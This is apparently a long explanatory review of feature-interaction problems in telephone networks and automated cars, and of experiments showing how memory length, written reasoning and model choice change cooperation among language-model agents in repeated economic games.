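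The remaining class covers problems of distributed systems, in which separate machines act without a common view of events. Suppose Alice calls Bob while he is busy and sets her phone to try again when he hangs up. Bob presses a button that calls back whoever rang last. When his line becomes free, both phones dial at once and each gets a busy signal. The same thing can happen again if they both retry. Zave gives a fully automatic version, in which the two features retry after about the same delay and keep failing, although both phones are idle between attempts.

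A feature that improves one person's phone service can also disable a feature that someone else uses. If Bob is on a call and has no call waiting, Alice hears a busy signal and can ask her phone to call back later. Once Bob adds call waiting, Alice no longer hears the busy signal that her callback feature depends on, so she can't use a feature she may be paying for.

Zave lists eight common causes, including conflicting goals, shared resources and assumptions about technology that later changes. Engineers hoped that internet telephony would end the problem, because it removed many limits on the signals that phones could exchange. According to Zave, it eased only one of the causes, the use of a single signal to mean several things.

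### Detection before release

Most researchers tried to find interactions before a feature reached customers. Au and Atlee described each feature as a state machine, a list of the states it can be in and the events that move it from one to another. Their software combined these machines and examined every state the combination could reach. It detected 11 of the 23 benchmark cases, and Au and Atlee expected it to detect 15 once they added a way to check assumptions. The screening failure was one of the four cases awaiting this addition. Seven of the other eight cases involved services or features that they could not describe in their notation. The method missed the last case, the pair of phones calling each other, because it ignored exact timing.

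Combining machines also made the analysis much larger. A group of calls had about 200 transitions between states when one participant had three-way calling, and about 1,000 when one had call waiting. When one participant had three-way calling and another had call waiting, there were more than 5,000, because either feature could act at almost any point in the other's operation.

The workshop community held a contest in 1998 to compare automated tools. Six contestants entered, according to *Feature interaction detection contest of the Fifth International Workshop on Feature Interactions* (2000). They had five months to analyse ten features, then about two weeks to check two new features against the original ten, much as a company would have to before adding to an existing service.

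Du Bousquet's team won with a tool that simulated four telephone users. One program generated random but physically possible actions, so no simulated user hung up twice without lifting the receiver in between. A second program checked after every step whether the features still met their requirements. The team ran about a million test cases on each of 78 configurations, which covered the twelve features singly and in pairs. Purely random users wasted many steps, since with four phones a user dials their own number one time in four, so the testers could steer the generator towards more useful behaviour.

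The tool reported 83 interactions. Checked against the contest committee's list of valid interactions, 14 of the reports were wrong and 19 interactions were missing, so the tool found roughly four in five of those on the list. Du Bousquet attributes both kinds of error mainly to the requirements rather than the search. One feature, Teen Line, restricted outgoing calls during homework hours. The team took this to mean that the subscriber should not pay for any calls in those hours, and so reported a fault when a forwarded call incurred a charge, but the committee had intended no such rule. The team also never wrote down what ends a call, because the feature descriptions left it implicit. Hanging up ends the call for most features, but with call waiting it can be a step within the call, and the tool missed several interactions as a result.

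The way the testers combined features also affected which faults they found. In one test, a subscriber had both call forwarding and a display of the caller's number. When a call was forwarded, the number appeared on the subscriber's own phone, which was not receiving the call, and not on the phone that was. If the simulation gave forwarding priority over the display, the test missed the first fault. The testers found more interactions when they let both features act and flagged any contradictory output.

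Du Bousquet then tried a model checker, a program that explores every reachable state and so can prove that a fault never occurs. It ran out of memory or time on 4 of the 12 pairs of features the team tried. Random testing had found 12 interactions among the 12 pairs. The model checker confirmed six of them, and the other six were all in the four pairs it could not handle. Where it finished, it gave a definite answer for every combination of subscribers, which random testing could not. But the team once obtained a proof that was false for real telephones, because the team's description of how users behave was too restrictive. Testing agents only with unrealistically polite partners could mislead in the same way.

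Both the winning simulation and the contest benchmark concentrated on pairs. The rules of a second contest, held in 2000 and published by the University of Stirling, encouraged entrants to consider interactions among three features as well. In the second phase, entrants had to check two new features, call transfer and group ringing, against all the earlier ones. The number of combinations grows quickly as features are added. Twelve features form 66 pairs and 220 groups of three, and a thirteenth adds 12 pairs and 66 groups of three. Testers can reduce the work with a covering array, a small set of configurations that together include every pair, or every group of three, of the settings.

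After ten years of such work, Calder and colleagues asked whether the field had made significant advances. Their pessimistic answer was that "the problem is still unresolved". Most studies had used few features and tested for interactions that researchers already knew about, although the contests had turned up unexpected ones. But they also thought this answer was too simple. Formal methods had shown that the problem is hard because adding a feature nearly always changes the original service, so a proof about the old system may not hold for the new one. Telephone companies also kept their methods private, so there may be better results that outsiders never saw.

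### Resolution during a call

A network can also resolve conflicts between features while people are using it. One approach adds a program called a feature manager, which monitors calls and controls which features may act. Early managers used a table showing whether each pair of features was compatible. With 100 features, the table needs 4,950 entries, and whoever fills in an entry has to know both features.

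Dave Marples and Evan Magill built a manager that needed no table. When more than one feature tried to handle the same event, it treated them as interacting. It then tried the possible responses, undoing each one, and chose one by a fixed order of precedence. The manager would catch the conflict between Bob's call waiting and call forwarding, which respond to the same busy line. It would probably miss the screening case, because Alice's feature has finished before Bob's forwarding begins.

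In the 1990s, Nancy Griffeth and Hugo Velthuijsen also tried negotiation. They represented features as software agents that exchanged proposals and counter-proposals until they found a goal acceptable to all parties. Unlike agents that run on language models, these agents had fixed goals and procedures. Calder and colleagues found no conclusive report of how well the method worked, though a commercial product did use a related design. Calder and colleagues expected negotiation to become more important as more services first interacted on a live network, where nobody could have tested them together beforehand.

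Many of the run-time methods could simply end the call as a last resort. Calder and colleagues defended this by arguing that losing one call matters little and that a clever solution might confuse users. The defence is weaker for an agent halfway through a task. If a purchasing agent stops after paying a deposit but before confirming delivery, it leaves its owner with a problem that starting again won't solve.

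Run-time methods became more attractive as governments opened telephone networks to competition. New companies could sell services on the same network, and they had commercial reasons not to reveal how those services worked. *Feature Interaction* argues that a company can still check its own services against each other in advance, but that checking for interactions between different companies' services may have to wait until run time. *Hybrid solutions to the feature interaction problem* also assumes that competing companies cannot or will not exchange information, and combines some analysis in advance with resolution during the call. The reviewers also asked which company has to fix the problem if services from several companies fail together, a question that technology alone could not answer.

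### Architectures that limit interactions

Designers can restrict how features combine instead of searching for bad combinations. In distributed feature composition, which Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave developed at AT&T, each feature is a separate box, and a call's signals travel through a chain of boxes. Each box can pass a signal on, change it, absorb it or send a new one. A box with nothing to do passes everything through unchanged. Features have no hidden way to affect each other, and their order in the chain determines which one receives a signal first.

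Suppose Alice calls Bob, who forwards to Carol. The call goes through Alice's boxes, then Bob's, then Carol's. If Carol has a do-not-disturb box, it receives the forwarded call like any other, which avoids the fault in Zave's example. Designers can also read and change the order of the boxes. But the architecture does not determine whether Alice's bar on calling Carol should override Bob's forwarding, so people still have to decide that.

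Calder and colleagues list this as one of the few approaches with a published industrial-scale trial. Its main drawback is that developers have to build their features to fit the architecture, which is easier to require within one company than across a market. The reviewers suspected that the cost of changing existing networks was one reason companies had not adopted run-time methods more widely, and the same obstacle applies here.

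### Vehicles

Features in a car can interact by controlling the same part. Calder and colleagues mention a frequently told example in which a thief hits the front of a parked car and all its doors unlock. Both features involved work as designed, but the safety feature treats the blow as a crash and unlocks the doors for passengers and rescuers, while the security feature is supposed to keep them locked.

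*Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2018) examined two versions of a self-driving system from the Luxembourg company IEE. The system had four features. Cruise control followed the car ahead at a safe distance, sign recognition obeyed traffic signs, pedestrian protection braked for people, and emergency braking did the same for other objects. All four could brake and accelerate, and the first two could also steer. A separate integration component received their commands and chose what to send to the brakes, throttle and steering.

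Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road as the car ahead speeds up. Cruise control would accelerate the car, while pedestrian protection would brake it. Engineers can write a rule that gives priority to the pedestrian. Other conflicts have no fixed answer. If the car ahead drives through a traffic light that is about to turn red, the right choice depends on whether it is safe to stop, given the car's speed, the weather and the distance to the car behind.

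The researchers ran the system in a simulator with one leading car, one pedestrian and one traffic sign. Each test set nine values, including the pedestrian's speed and direction, the sign's position and one of ten levels of fog. Each simulation took up to a few minutes, so the researchers could not try every combination. They used a search algorithm that kept the most promising tests, combined and altered them, and ran the new tests.

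The algorithm measured how promising each test was by giving it a score between 0 and 3 for every pairing of a safety requirement with a branch in the integration component's code. A branch is one of the paths the code can take.

| Score | What the test has achieved |
|---|---|
| Above 2 | It has not reached the branch |
| Above 1, up to 2 | It has reached the branch, but the integration component has not replaced the relevant feature's command with a less safe one |
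| Above 0, up to 1 | The component has replaced the command with a less safe one, but the car has not broken the requirement |
| 0 | The car has also broken the requirement |

Within each band, the score falls as the test gets closer to the next band. A distance of x becomes x/(x + 1), so a car that comes within 4 metres of the pedestrian scores 0.8, one that comes within 1 metre scores 0.5, and a collision scores 0. The condition about replaced commands separates interactions from ordinary faults. If pedestrian protection failed to detect the pedestrian, the car might hit someone, but the fault would be in that one feature. A tester looking for social regressions makes the same separation by requiring that S has not fallen.

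On average, the search found 5.9 undesired interactions in one version of the system and 7.2 in the other. IEE's engineers had already written rules for the conflicts they knew about, and they confirmed that the interactions the search found were real faults and new to them. The method found more than twice as many as either of two simpler searches, one that tried only to reach every branch and one that also tried to break the safety requirements. This is stronger evidence than the telephone benchmark because nobody had planted or listed these faults beforehand. But it comes from simulations of two versions of one partial system, so it gives no estimate of how often such faults occur on the road. In 2020 Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues followed this work with *Automated repair of feature interaction failures in automated driving systems*, which addresses how to correct such faults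 automatically.

In *Variable-Specific Resolutions for Feature Interactions* (2014), Cecylia Bocovich and Joanne Atlee of the University of Waterloo proposed a way to resolve conflicts between features while the car is moving. Each thing that features control gets one default rule, instead of a rule for each combination of features. For example, if several features request different braking forces, the car could always apply the strongest. A new feature that uses only the brakes then needs no new rule. A simple default can still be wrong, because the strongest braking protects a pedestrian in front but may cause a collision with a car close behind.

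Features also interact through the car's movement on the road, even when they share no part of the car. If one feature slows the car, the distance to the vehicle ahead changes, and another feature reacts to the new distance. Cars affect each other in the same way. Suppose every car in a line has cruise control that responds a little too strongly, so each car slows by 10 percent more than the one ahead. If the first car slows by 2 km/h, the second slows by 2.2, a difference that a tester with two cars would hardly notice. But the eleventh car slows by about 5 km/h and the twenty-first by about 13. Traffic engineers call this string instability. It can occur without any two features sending conflicting commands or any car breaking a safety requirement.

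UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, requires carmakers to consider interactions between systems before they change a vehicle's software. A carmaker must have a process for identifying how the updated system depends on and affects other systems. Before it issues an update, it must confirm that the new software is compatible with the last known hardware and software of the vehicles that will receive it. It must also assess and record whether the update will affect any system that regulators have approved or that the vehicle needs to operate safely, and whether the update will add or change functions.

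The regulation requires processes and records but lets the maker choose how to look for interactions. A maker that overlooked a dependency could therefore follow its process and still miss the resulting fault, as IEE's engineers missed theirs. The checks also cover only the updated vehicle's own systems, so they would not reveal how a thousand cars with new cruise control would affect the older cars behind them.

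### What carries over to agents

One event can trigger several agents, just as a busy line triggers several telephone features. If a customer's complaint reaches both a refund agent and a replacement agent, the customer may get the money and a second product, even though either agent alone would have handled the complaint correctly. Zave describes a similar telephone case. A conference service rings Alice, and her call-finding feature answers with a recorded request to wait. The service treats the recording as a person, asks it for a code, gets no reply and hangs up before Alice can reach the phone.

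Agents also compete for shared resources. The single bridge on a telephone line resembles a server that overloaded when all of Ezaki and colleagues' agents chose it. Bocovich and Atlee's approach suggests attaching a rule to the resource instead of to each pair of agents that might use it. One such rule is the fee for jumping the queue in the booking example, which would apply even to agents that nobody knew about when the machine's owner set it.

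The problem of having many vendors applies almost unchanged to AI agents. A firm can test its own agents against each other, but it usually cannot inspect those of its suppliers and rivals. The furniture maker, for example, would be in the same position as a telephone company after deregulation, because the five selling agents belong to other firms. It could still send them messages and observe the replies. Some feature managers used the same method to get information about features without access to their code.

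Old versions remain in service beside new ones, and an update can break something that has not changed. In *What is a Feature Interaction?*, Thüm (2026) recalls using a baby-monitor app in 2012 that alerted parents by telephoning them. It had worked for months after careful trials. Then the Skype app on the same phone updated itself, and the phone began asking whether to make each call through Skype. This made the alarm of little use, because the phone was beside a sleeping baby and the call waited for someone to press a button. Skype's developers could have tested their update thoroughly without finding the problem. Thüm asks which of 3.5 million Android apps interact, and who is to blame when they do. That many apps form about six trillion pairs, too many for any developer to test.

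### Where agents differ

Telephone features had specifications, which most agents lack. In the 1998 contest, the specification for call forwarding was a diagram with 16 states and 20 transitions. Nobody can draw such a diagram for a language model that negotiates with suppliers. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) argues that the difference is smaller than it looks, because software engineers have always worked with weak or wrong specifications. The contest somewhat supports this argument, since a winning team misjudged what several features were supposed to do even with formal diagrams. But the diagrams let the team simulate a feature exactly, whereas testers of agents have to run the actual system.

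Agents also behave differently from run to run. In telephony, a tester who finds a sequence of events that breaks a requirement can usually replay it, and one such sequence is enough to prove that the interaction exists. If two agents fall into a damaging exchange in 2 percent of their dealings, a tester who runs 50 trials has a 36 percent chance of missing it, and needs 149 trials for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Seeing it once doesn't show that the upgrade made it more common.

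The largest difference is that agents adapt to each other. Bob's forwarding feature treats Alice's thousandth call the same way as her first, so a joint test stays valid until somebody changes the software. Two agents that revise their plans every round, as Lee's do, may behave well throughout a test and then change their behavior afterward. A telephone feature that loses to a higher-ranked one does nothing, but an adaptive agent may respond to a rule that blocks one course of action by finding another.

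Adaptation can also help. Zave's two phones could keep calling each other indefinitely because both features retried after about the same delay. An agent that remembered the failures could wait longer, or send a message and let the other side call. But two agents running on the same model may wait equally long and call again at the same time.

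## Experiments on longer memory

Memory is an easy upgrade to study because an experimenter can show an agent more past rounds without changing the model, instructions or partners. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues did this with seven open-weight models (models anyone can download and run), ranging in size from about 7 billion parameters (Mistral-7B) to about 120 billion (GPT-OSS-120B). Each model played the four games described earlier with copies of itself, at history lengths of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 rounds. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 756 games.

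In every round, an agent received the rules, the visible past rounds with everyone's choices and points, and an instruction to maximise its own total in the long run. The choices had neutral labels such as A0 and A1. The agent reasoned in writing, in at most 500 words, before choosing. The stated chance of another round was 99 percent, but the games apparently always ran to the limit of 500 rounds, since the averages cover 500 rounds and some of the quoted reasoning comes from the last one. If the games had stopped at random, fewer than one in a hundred would have lasted that long.

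### From no memory to eighty rounds

Giving the models two rounds of memory instead of none raised cooperation in all 28 combinations of model and game, as one would expect from the folk theorem. A single round lowered cooperation in four combinations. With more than two rounds, Liu and colleagues counted 10 combinations in which cooperation stayed at 95 percent or more and 18 in which it decayed. The table gives cooperation rates, in percent, for five of the 28 combinations.

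| Rounds visible | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 23.4 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 1.4 | 0.1 | 51.2 | 44.9 | 31.8 | 20.4 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods game | 0.0 | 72.5 | 75.4 | 50.4 | 23.1 | 13.1 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveler's dilemma | 25.9 | 98.3 | 88.9 | 50.2 | 34.7 | 61.9 | 8.0 |
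| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods game | 2.9 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Some of these classifications are borderline. The stable group includes Qwen2.5-Coder in the trust game, where cooperation dipped to 90.2 percent with ten rounds visible, and the declining group includes Mistral-7B in the same game, where it fell only from 37.8 to 34.8 percent. But in 15 of the 18 declining combinations, cooperation fell by more than 20 percentage points between history lengths of 2 and 80. The other three all involved Mistral-7B.

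With longer memory, cooperation declined in two of the seven models in the prisoner's dilemma and in six in the trust game. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma at every history length from 1 upwards, but its cooperation rate in the trust game fell from 92.7 to 7.3 percent, a drop that a test using only the prisoner's dilemma would have missed.

Cooperation rates can also exaggerate the harm, as the traveler's dilemma's scoring would suggest. In that game, the cooperation rates of Qwen2.5-Coder and GPT-OSS-120B both fell by about 80 percentage points when the history length increased from 2 to 80. Qwen's average score fell only from 4.85 to 3.97, because its pairs mostly claimed slightly less than the maximum. GPT-OSS-120B's average score fell from 4.77 to 2.43, close to the lowest score two players can get when their claims match.

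The damage also grew over time. Gemma-3-12B's average score in the trust game fell from 8.59 to 5.19 when Liu and colleagues weighted all rounds equally, but only from 8.79 to 6.32 when they gave early rounds more weight. A test that stopped after a few dozen rounds would have shown a smaller difference.

Each combination was run only three times, so some averages are unreliable. With 40 rounds visible, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34.2 percent cooperation in the traveler's dilemma, with a standard deviation of 46.6 points. Those figures would result if the agents cooperated almost throughout one run and hardly at all in the other two, and the average would then describe none of the runs. For GPT-OSS-20B in the public goods game with 80 rounds visible, the paper reports 5.2 percent cooperation in its main results and 21.2 percent in a later comparison. The trust game results are more reliable. Cooperation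 fell for Gemma-3-12B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-4-Scout at every step from 2 visible rounds to 80, with standard deviations of about 5 points or less.

### Clean records

A longer history lengthens the prompt, which may make a model less reliable, and also shows the model more past defections. To separate these effects, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds visible in the trust game but replaced all except the latest two with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated and earned 10 points. The table compares the cooperation rates, in percent.

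| | Last 2 rounds only | 80 real rounds | 78 invented, 2 real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2 | 9.5 | 84.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7 | 3.4 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8 | 6.9 | 97.4 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 45.0 | 2.2 | 87.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 | 34.8 | 45.4 |

Cooperation recovered even though the prompt covered as many rounds as before, so length alone cannot explain the decline. The recovery faded as real rounds returned to the prompt. With 40 real rounds, cooperation was back at 11 percent for Gemma-3-12B and 12 percent for Llama-4-Scout.

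With the invented rounds, cooperation rose above its level with a two-round memory in all five models, and in Llama-3.3-70B it was almost twice that level. Removing bad memories should only have returned cooperation to the two-round level. The invented rounds also gave the agent evidence that its partner had almost always cooperated.

The test also doesn't show why the content matters. In the strict-agent calculation, longer memory did harm because the agent held old errors against its partner. A language model may instead continue whatever pattern fills its prompt. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied this tendency in agents working alone and calls it experience-following. Some of the reasoning in *The Memory Curse* looks like experience-following. In round 500, with 80 rounds visible, GPT-OSS-20B wrote out the record of the previous round,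 in which everyone had kept their point, and then kept its own again.

A result from the traveler's dilemma also fits copying better than resentment. Liu and colleagues invented a history that mixed rounds in which both players claimed 5 with rounds in which both claimed 2. GPT-OSS-20B then claimed 5 only 3 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent when every invented round was cooperative. Neither player cheats the other when both claim 2, so the agent had little to resent. It did have a reason to expect another low claim, and the best response to a claim of 2 is to claim 2 as well.

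Clean records would be a poor remedy in practice because they hide real defections. A supplier's agent that cheated every time would look honest in 78 of 80 rounds.

In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues found that hiding an opponent's past defections did not restore cooperation. Four commercial models from OpenAI and Google played 20 rounds against a script that always defected. Late in the game, the researchers deleted the script's defections from some agents' records. Cooperation fell by 5.1 points among those agents and by 5.4 among agents with untouched records. Monoli and colleagues conclude that the agents' behaviour had already set. However, the script had never cooperated, so the deletion presumably left the agents with almost no record, whereas Liu and colleagues supplied a friendly one. Defecting was also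 the best response to this opponent, and because the opponent could not adapt, the experiment tested each agent only on its own.

### Written reasoning

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with an instruction to output only the choice. With 80 rounds visible, cooperation was higher without written reasoning in 17 of the 28 combinations, lower in four and the same in seven. The difference was largest for Llama-3.3-70B in the trust game, where it cooperated 6.9 percent of the time with written reasoning and 100 percent without. But in the public goods game, Gemma-3-12B contributed 53 percent of the time with written reasoning and never without it.

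Some models declined with or without written reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, fell from 90.6 to 1.6 percent in the trust game without it as the history length increased from 2 to 80. Written reasoning therefore deepens the decline in many cases but cannot be its only cause. The comparison is less reliable for the two GPT-OSS models because their maker trained them to work through a problem before answering, so they may have done so even when told to leave out the explanation.

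One batch may also contain an error. Without written reasoning, Gemma-3-12B contributed 79 percent of the time in the public goods game with three rounds visible and never at any other history length. Several other models' results also jump at three rounds, to roughly their levels with written reasoning. Such an error would not affect the comparison at 80 rounds.

To study the models' motives, Liu and colleagues counted words in 378,000 pieces of reasoning. In GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, words such as "trust" and "mutual" fell by 57 percent between history lengths of 2 and 80, while words such as "betray" and "risk" became slightly rarer. They infer that the models lose the intention to cooperate and do not become more suspicious. This is weak evidence, because an agent that is already cooperating will write more about cooperation. In a second count, they compared words about the future with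 words they took as signs of defensive, backward-looking reasoning, such as "pattern" and "consistently". But any agent that has to describe 80 rounds will need such words, whatever it intends. In one of their own examples of stable cooperation, Llama-4-Scout observes that both players have "consistently" made the highest claim.

### Training a model to look ahead

Liu and colleagues also tested their explanation by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for Mistral-7B, which they had classed as declining in all four games. They trained it on 1,751 samples of reasoning about the public goods game, selected for their focus on long-term consequences. With 80 rounds visible, cooperation rose from 50 to 100 percent in that game, from 85 to 100 in the prisoner's dilemma, from 35 to 100 in the trust game and from 17 to 96 in the traveler's dilemma. The traveler's dilemma result is the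 most informative because the cooperative choice in that game has a different label from the one in the training data. It was also the least stable, with up to a quarter of the runs collapsing into low claims at some history lengths.

The selection ignored which choice each sample led to, but 98 percent of forward-looking samples ended in a contribution. The adapter may therefore have taught Mistral-7B to cooperate whatever its partner does. Games between copies of the adapted model cannot rule this out. Against a constant defector in the prisoner's dilemma, a model that always cooperates earns 0 per round, while defecting would earn it 100. An upgrade like this could raise W among copies and make the agent easier for other agents to cheat.

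The model's solo scores hardly changed. It solved 35.4 percent of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test, up from 33.0, and answered 48.2 percent of the general knowledge questions in TriviaQA, down from 48.9. Ordinary tests would not have revealed how much its behaviour towards other agents had changed.

### Upgrading one agent in a group

In all these games, every agent had the same memory length. Liu and colleagues also paired an agent that saw 2 rounds with one that saw 80, which corresponds to one owner upgrading before the other. The table gives the pair's overall cooperation rate in the trust game, in percent.

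| | Neither upgraded | One upgraded | Both upgraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2 | 27.8 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7 | 13.8 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.1 | 22.5 | 6.1 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 45.2 | 18.2 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 | 35.6 | 34.8 |

For every model, more than half of the total fall came with the first upgrade. A trial with a single upgraded agent would have detected this regression, but not the regression at the German fuel stations.

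Within each mixed pair, the agent with the longer memory cooperated less, by between 10 and 28 points. Liu and colleagues call this agent a grudge-holder and blame it for the breakdown. But the short-memory agent was always the first player, and the two roles in the trust game have different incentives, so the gap between the agents reflects role as well as memory. Role does not confound the fall in the pair's overall cooperation rate, since the roles stayed the same.

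In the public goods game, giving some agents longer memories slightly reduced their owners' earnings and reduced those of the owner who had changed nothing far more. When two GPT-OSS-20B agents with long memories played with one that saw only two rounds, the long-memory agents contributed 5 percent of the time and the other 37.7 percent. Under the game's rules, the short-memory agent would earn about 0.86 points per round, less than the one point it started with, and its partners about 1.19 each. All three would have earned about 1.24 if none had received the upgrade.

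Llama-4-Scout did not follow this pattern. Its groups contributed 82.6 percent of the time when all three agents had short memories, 88.7 percent when one had a long memory, 90.1 percent when two did and 45.8 percent when all three did. A gradual rollout would have looked like a success until the last agent was upgraded. The size of the drop is uncertain because the final figure has a standard deviation of 24 points over three runs. However, the results for mixed groups contradict Liu and colleagues' general statement that each added long memory makes the group worse off.

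### People with limited memory

Liu and colleagues compare their results with an experiment on people. In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had 368 students in Beijing play a prisoner's dilemma in groups of eight, with a random anonymous partner in each round. The payoffs were in the same proportions as in *The Memory Curse*. Since the students could not tell whom they were facing, the only history they could use was on the screen, which showed the choices the two partners had made in their most recent meetings. The number of meetings shown ranged from zero to four, depending on the session.

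When students saw no history, their cooperation sank to about 10 percent. It peaked at about 60 percent when they saw two past meetings, significantly higher than with none or with four. Many of the models show a similar peak, but the students' decline after it was mild. Those who saw four meetings still ended up cooperating more than half the time. The experiment did not test longer histories.

Between 70 and 80 percent of the students mostly matched their partner's record. Ma and colleagues model the chance that such a person cooperates as

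(n/L)^(αL) × (1 − σ^L),

where L is the number of visible meetings, n is the number in which the partner cooperated, α is about 0.097 and σ about 0.30. The first factor makes a mixed record count more heavily against the partner as it gets longer. The second makes a spotless record more reassuring as it gets longer. Going from two meetings to four, the chance of cooperating with a partner who has always cooperated rises from 91 to 99 percent, and with one who has cooperated half the time it falls from 80 to 76 percent.

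This would explain why longer memory leaves some pairs untouched and ruins others. It gives a pair that starts well more reason to continue and makes it harder for a pair that starts badly to recover. Many of the stable combinations in *The Memory Curse* had perfect or nearly perfect records from the start. However, Ma and colleagues fitted the formula to histories of at most four meetings, and the equilibrium they derive from it is stable only up to ten, so the formula cannot predict behaviour with a history of 80.

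### Groups in which memory helped

The effect of longer memory can reverse between models from the same company. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) placed 100 agents on a simulated plane, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours and could move towards or away from them. Each agent had personality scores and could see up to three past interactions with each neighbour. The table gives average cooperation over ten trials, in percent.

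| Past interactions visible | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.9 | 26.0 | 13.9 | 7.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9 | 56.4 | 63.0 | 76.6 |

The Gemini agents formed one large cooperative cluster when they had no memory, but scattered across the plane as isolated defectors when they could see three past interactions. The Gemma agents did roughly the reverse. The characters the agents were asked to play also mattered. Among Gemini agents that could see one past interaction, those with higher agreeableness scores cooperated more, with a correlation of 0.55.

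The Gemini result is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that a little memory helps, though the two seem to conflict. An agent with no history in this experiment still saw whether each neighbour was currently cooperating, which is close to a history length of 1 in *The Memory Curse*. In both studies, then, cooperation can be highest when agents see only the latest move.

Hishiki and colleagues suggest that Gemini's more extensive safety training makes it cautious, so it treats its history as a series of warnings. As the models were given more history, a program that rates the mood of sentences scored Gemini's remarks about the past as more negative and Gemma's as less negative. This pattern held in the first 30 steps, before the groups had settled. But the two models also differ in size, design and training data, so comparing them cannot show that safety training is the cause.

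In an older experiment, longer memory made Llama 2 more cooperative, but the improvement may have reflected a weakness in the model. In *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), Llama 2 began defecting within about ten rounds of a 100-round game. When it could see only the last ten rounds, it never stopped defecting, but when it could see the full history, it returned to complete cooperation after round 50. The paper attributes this partly to Llama 2's limited ability to draw lessons from long prompts. History length did not change the behavior of Llama 3 or GPT-3.5.

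Memory of what others report may work better than a longer list of past moves. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), self-interested agents wrote free-form judgements of each other while playing donation games, in which an agent can give up some of its own resources to give another a larger benefit. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) summarises the result as showing that such gossip can sustain cooperation when agents read it before they decide. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) describes a related system in which, after each interaction, an agent rates how satisfied it was, decides whether to tell someone, and picks a listener using its stored reputations and relationships. According to *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, this system depends on starting with some altruistic agents. A shared reputation discourages defection more than a private record does, because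 an agent that defects also loses the cooperation of agents it has never met. However, sharing reputations would also let one false accusation spread through the whole group.

### Memory in working agents

In all the history-length experiments, agents received an exact list of moves, but working agents often rely on summaries. *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), explains that software can compress older material to extend a session. Details left out of the summary may then be hard to recover, and a mistaken conclusion can outlast the material that led to it. If the furniture maker's agent reduced two years of orders to "supplier C delivers late", it would lose the fact that a flood had caused both delays, along with dozens of small complaints against the other suppliers. Summaries could therefore make an agent more or less forgiving, and experiments with exact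 records cannot show which.

Longer memory may also not meet the other half of the definition, which requires that S does not fall. Liu and colleagues measured group outcomes at each history length but not solo performance, and two studies suggest that longer memory can reduce solo performance. In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026), all the models became less accurate at identifying a player's strategy from a record of its moves as the record grew from 100 rounds to 1,000. The research institute Harvard D3 reports in its summary of experience-following that agents that stored every experience did significantly worse than those that stored selectively. Where solo performance falls, an ordinary test of the longer memory should reveal the problem before the agent interacts with other people's agents.

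## Experiments on stronger reasoning, tools and communication

An owner can make an agent reason more by telling its model to work through each problem before answering, or by switching to a model trained to do so. Liu and colleagues varied the instruction and found that written reasoning lowered cooperation more often than it raised it. Two studies from 2025 reported large drops in cooperation, mostly from comparing different models.

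### Reasoning and the public good

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used a single-round public goods game with four players. Contributed points are doubled and split equally, so each point returns half a point to its contributor. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 when it first reasoned through 15 steps. Most of the drop came with the first five or six steps. Asking the model to reconsider its initial answer similarly lowered contributions by 58 percent.

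GPT-4o wrote the list of steps, and one five-step list ended with considering uncertainty and ensuring self-interest. A model that follows such a list will tend to keep its points, so part of the fall may come from the content of the steps rather than their number.

Li and Shirado then compared models with and without built-in reasoning. The table shows how many times out of 100 each one cooperated.

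| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off → on | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

The Claude comparison isolates reasoning best because it switches a setting on a single model. The falls it shows are small. The models in the other pairs also differ in training. DeepSeek-V3 almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without built-in reasoning, so a model can defect without deliberating at length.

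Keeping the points is not a mistake in a game played only once. These results show how far reasoning reduces unconditional generosity, which matters less to a furniture maker that deals with the same five suppliers every week. Li and Shirado therefore also ran ten-round games in groups of four, with different mixes of GPT-4o and o1 and 100 runs per mix. The agents were told only that future interactions were uncertain.

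All-GPT-4o groups kept cooperating at a very high rate and earned 3,932 points on average. All-o1 groups cooperated about 20 percent of the time and earned 740, or 19 percent as much. That nearly matches the ratio of the cooperation rates, which suggests that the totals count only the points the pool added. If they had included the players' starting points, the all-o1 groups would have ended with roughly 60 percent as much as the all-GPT-4o groups.

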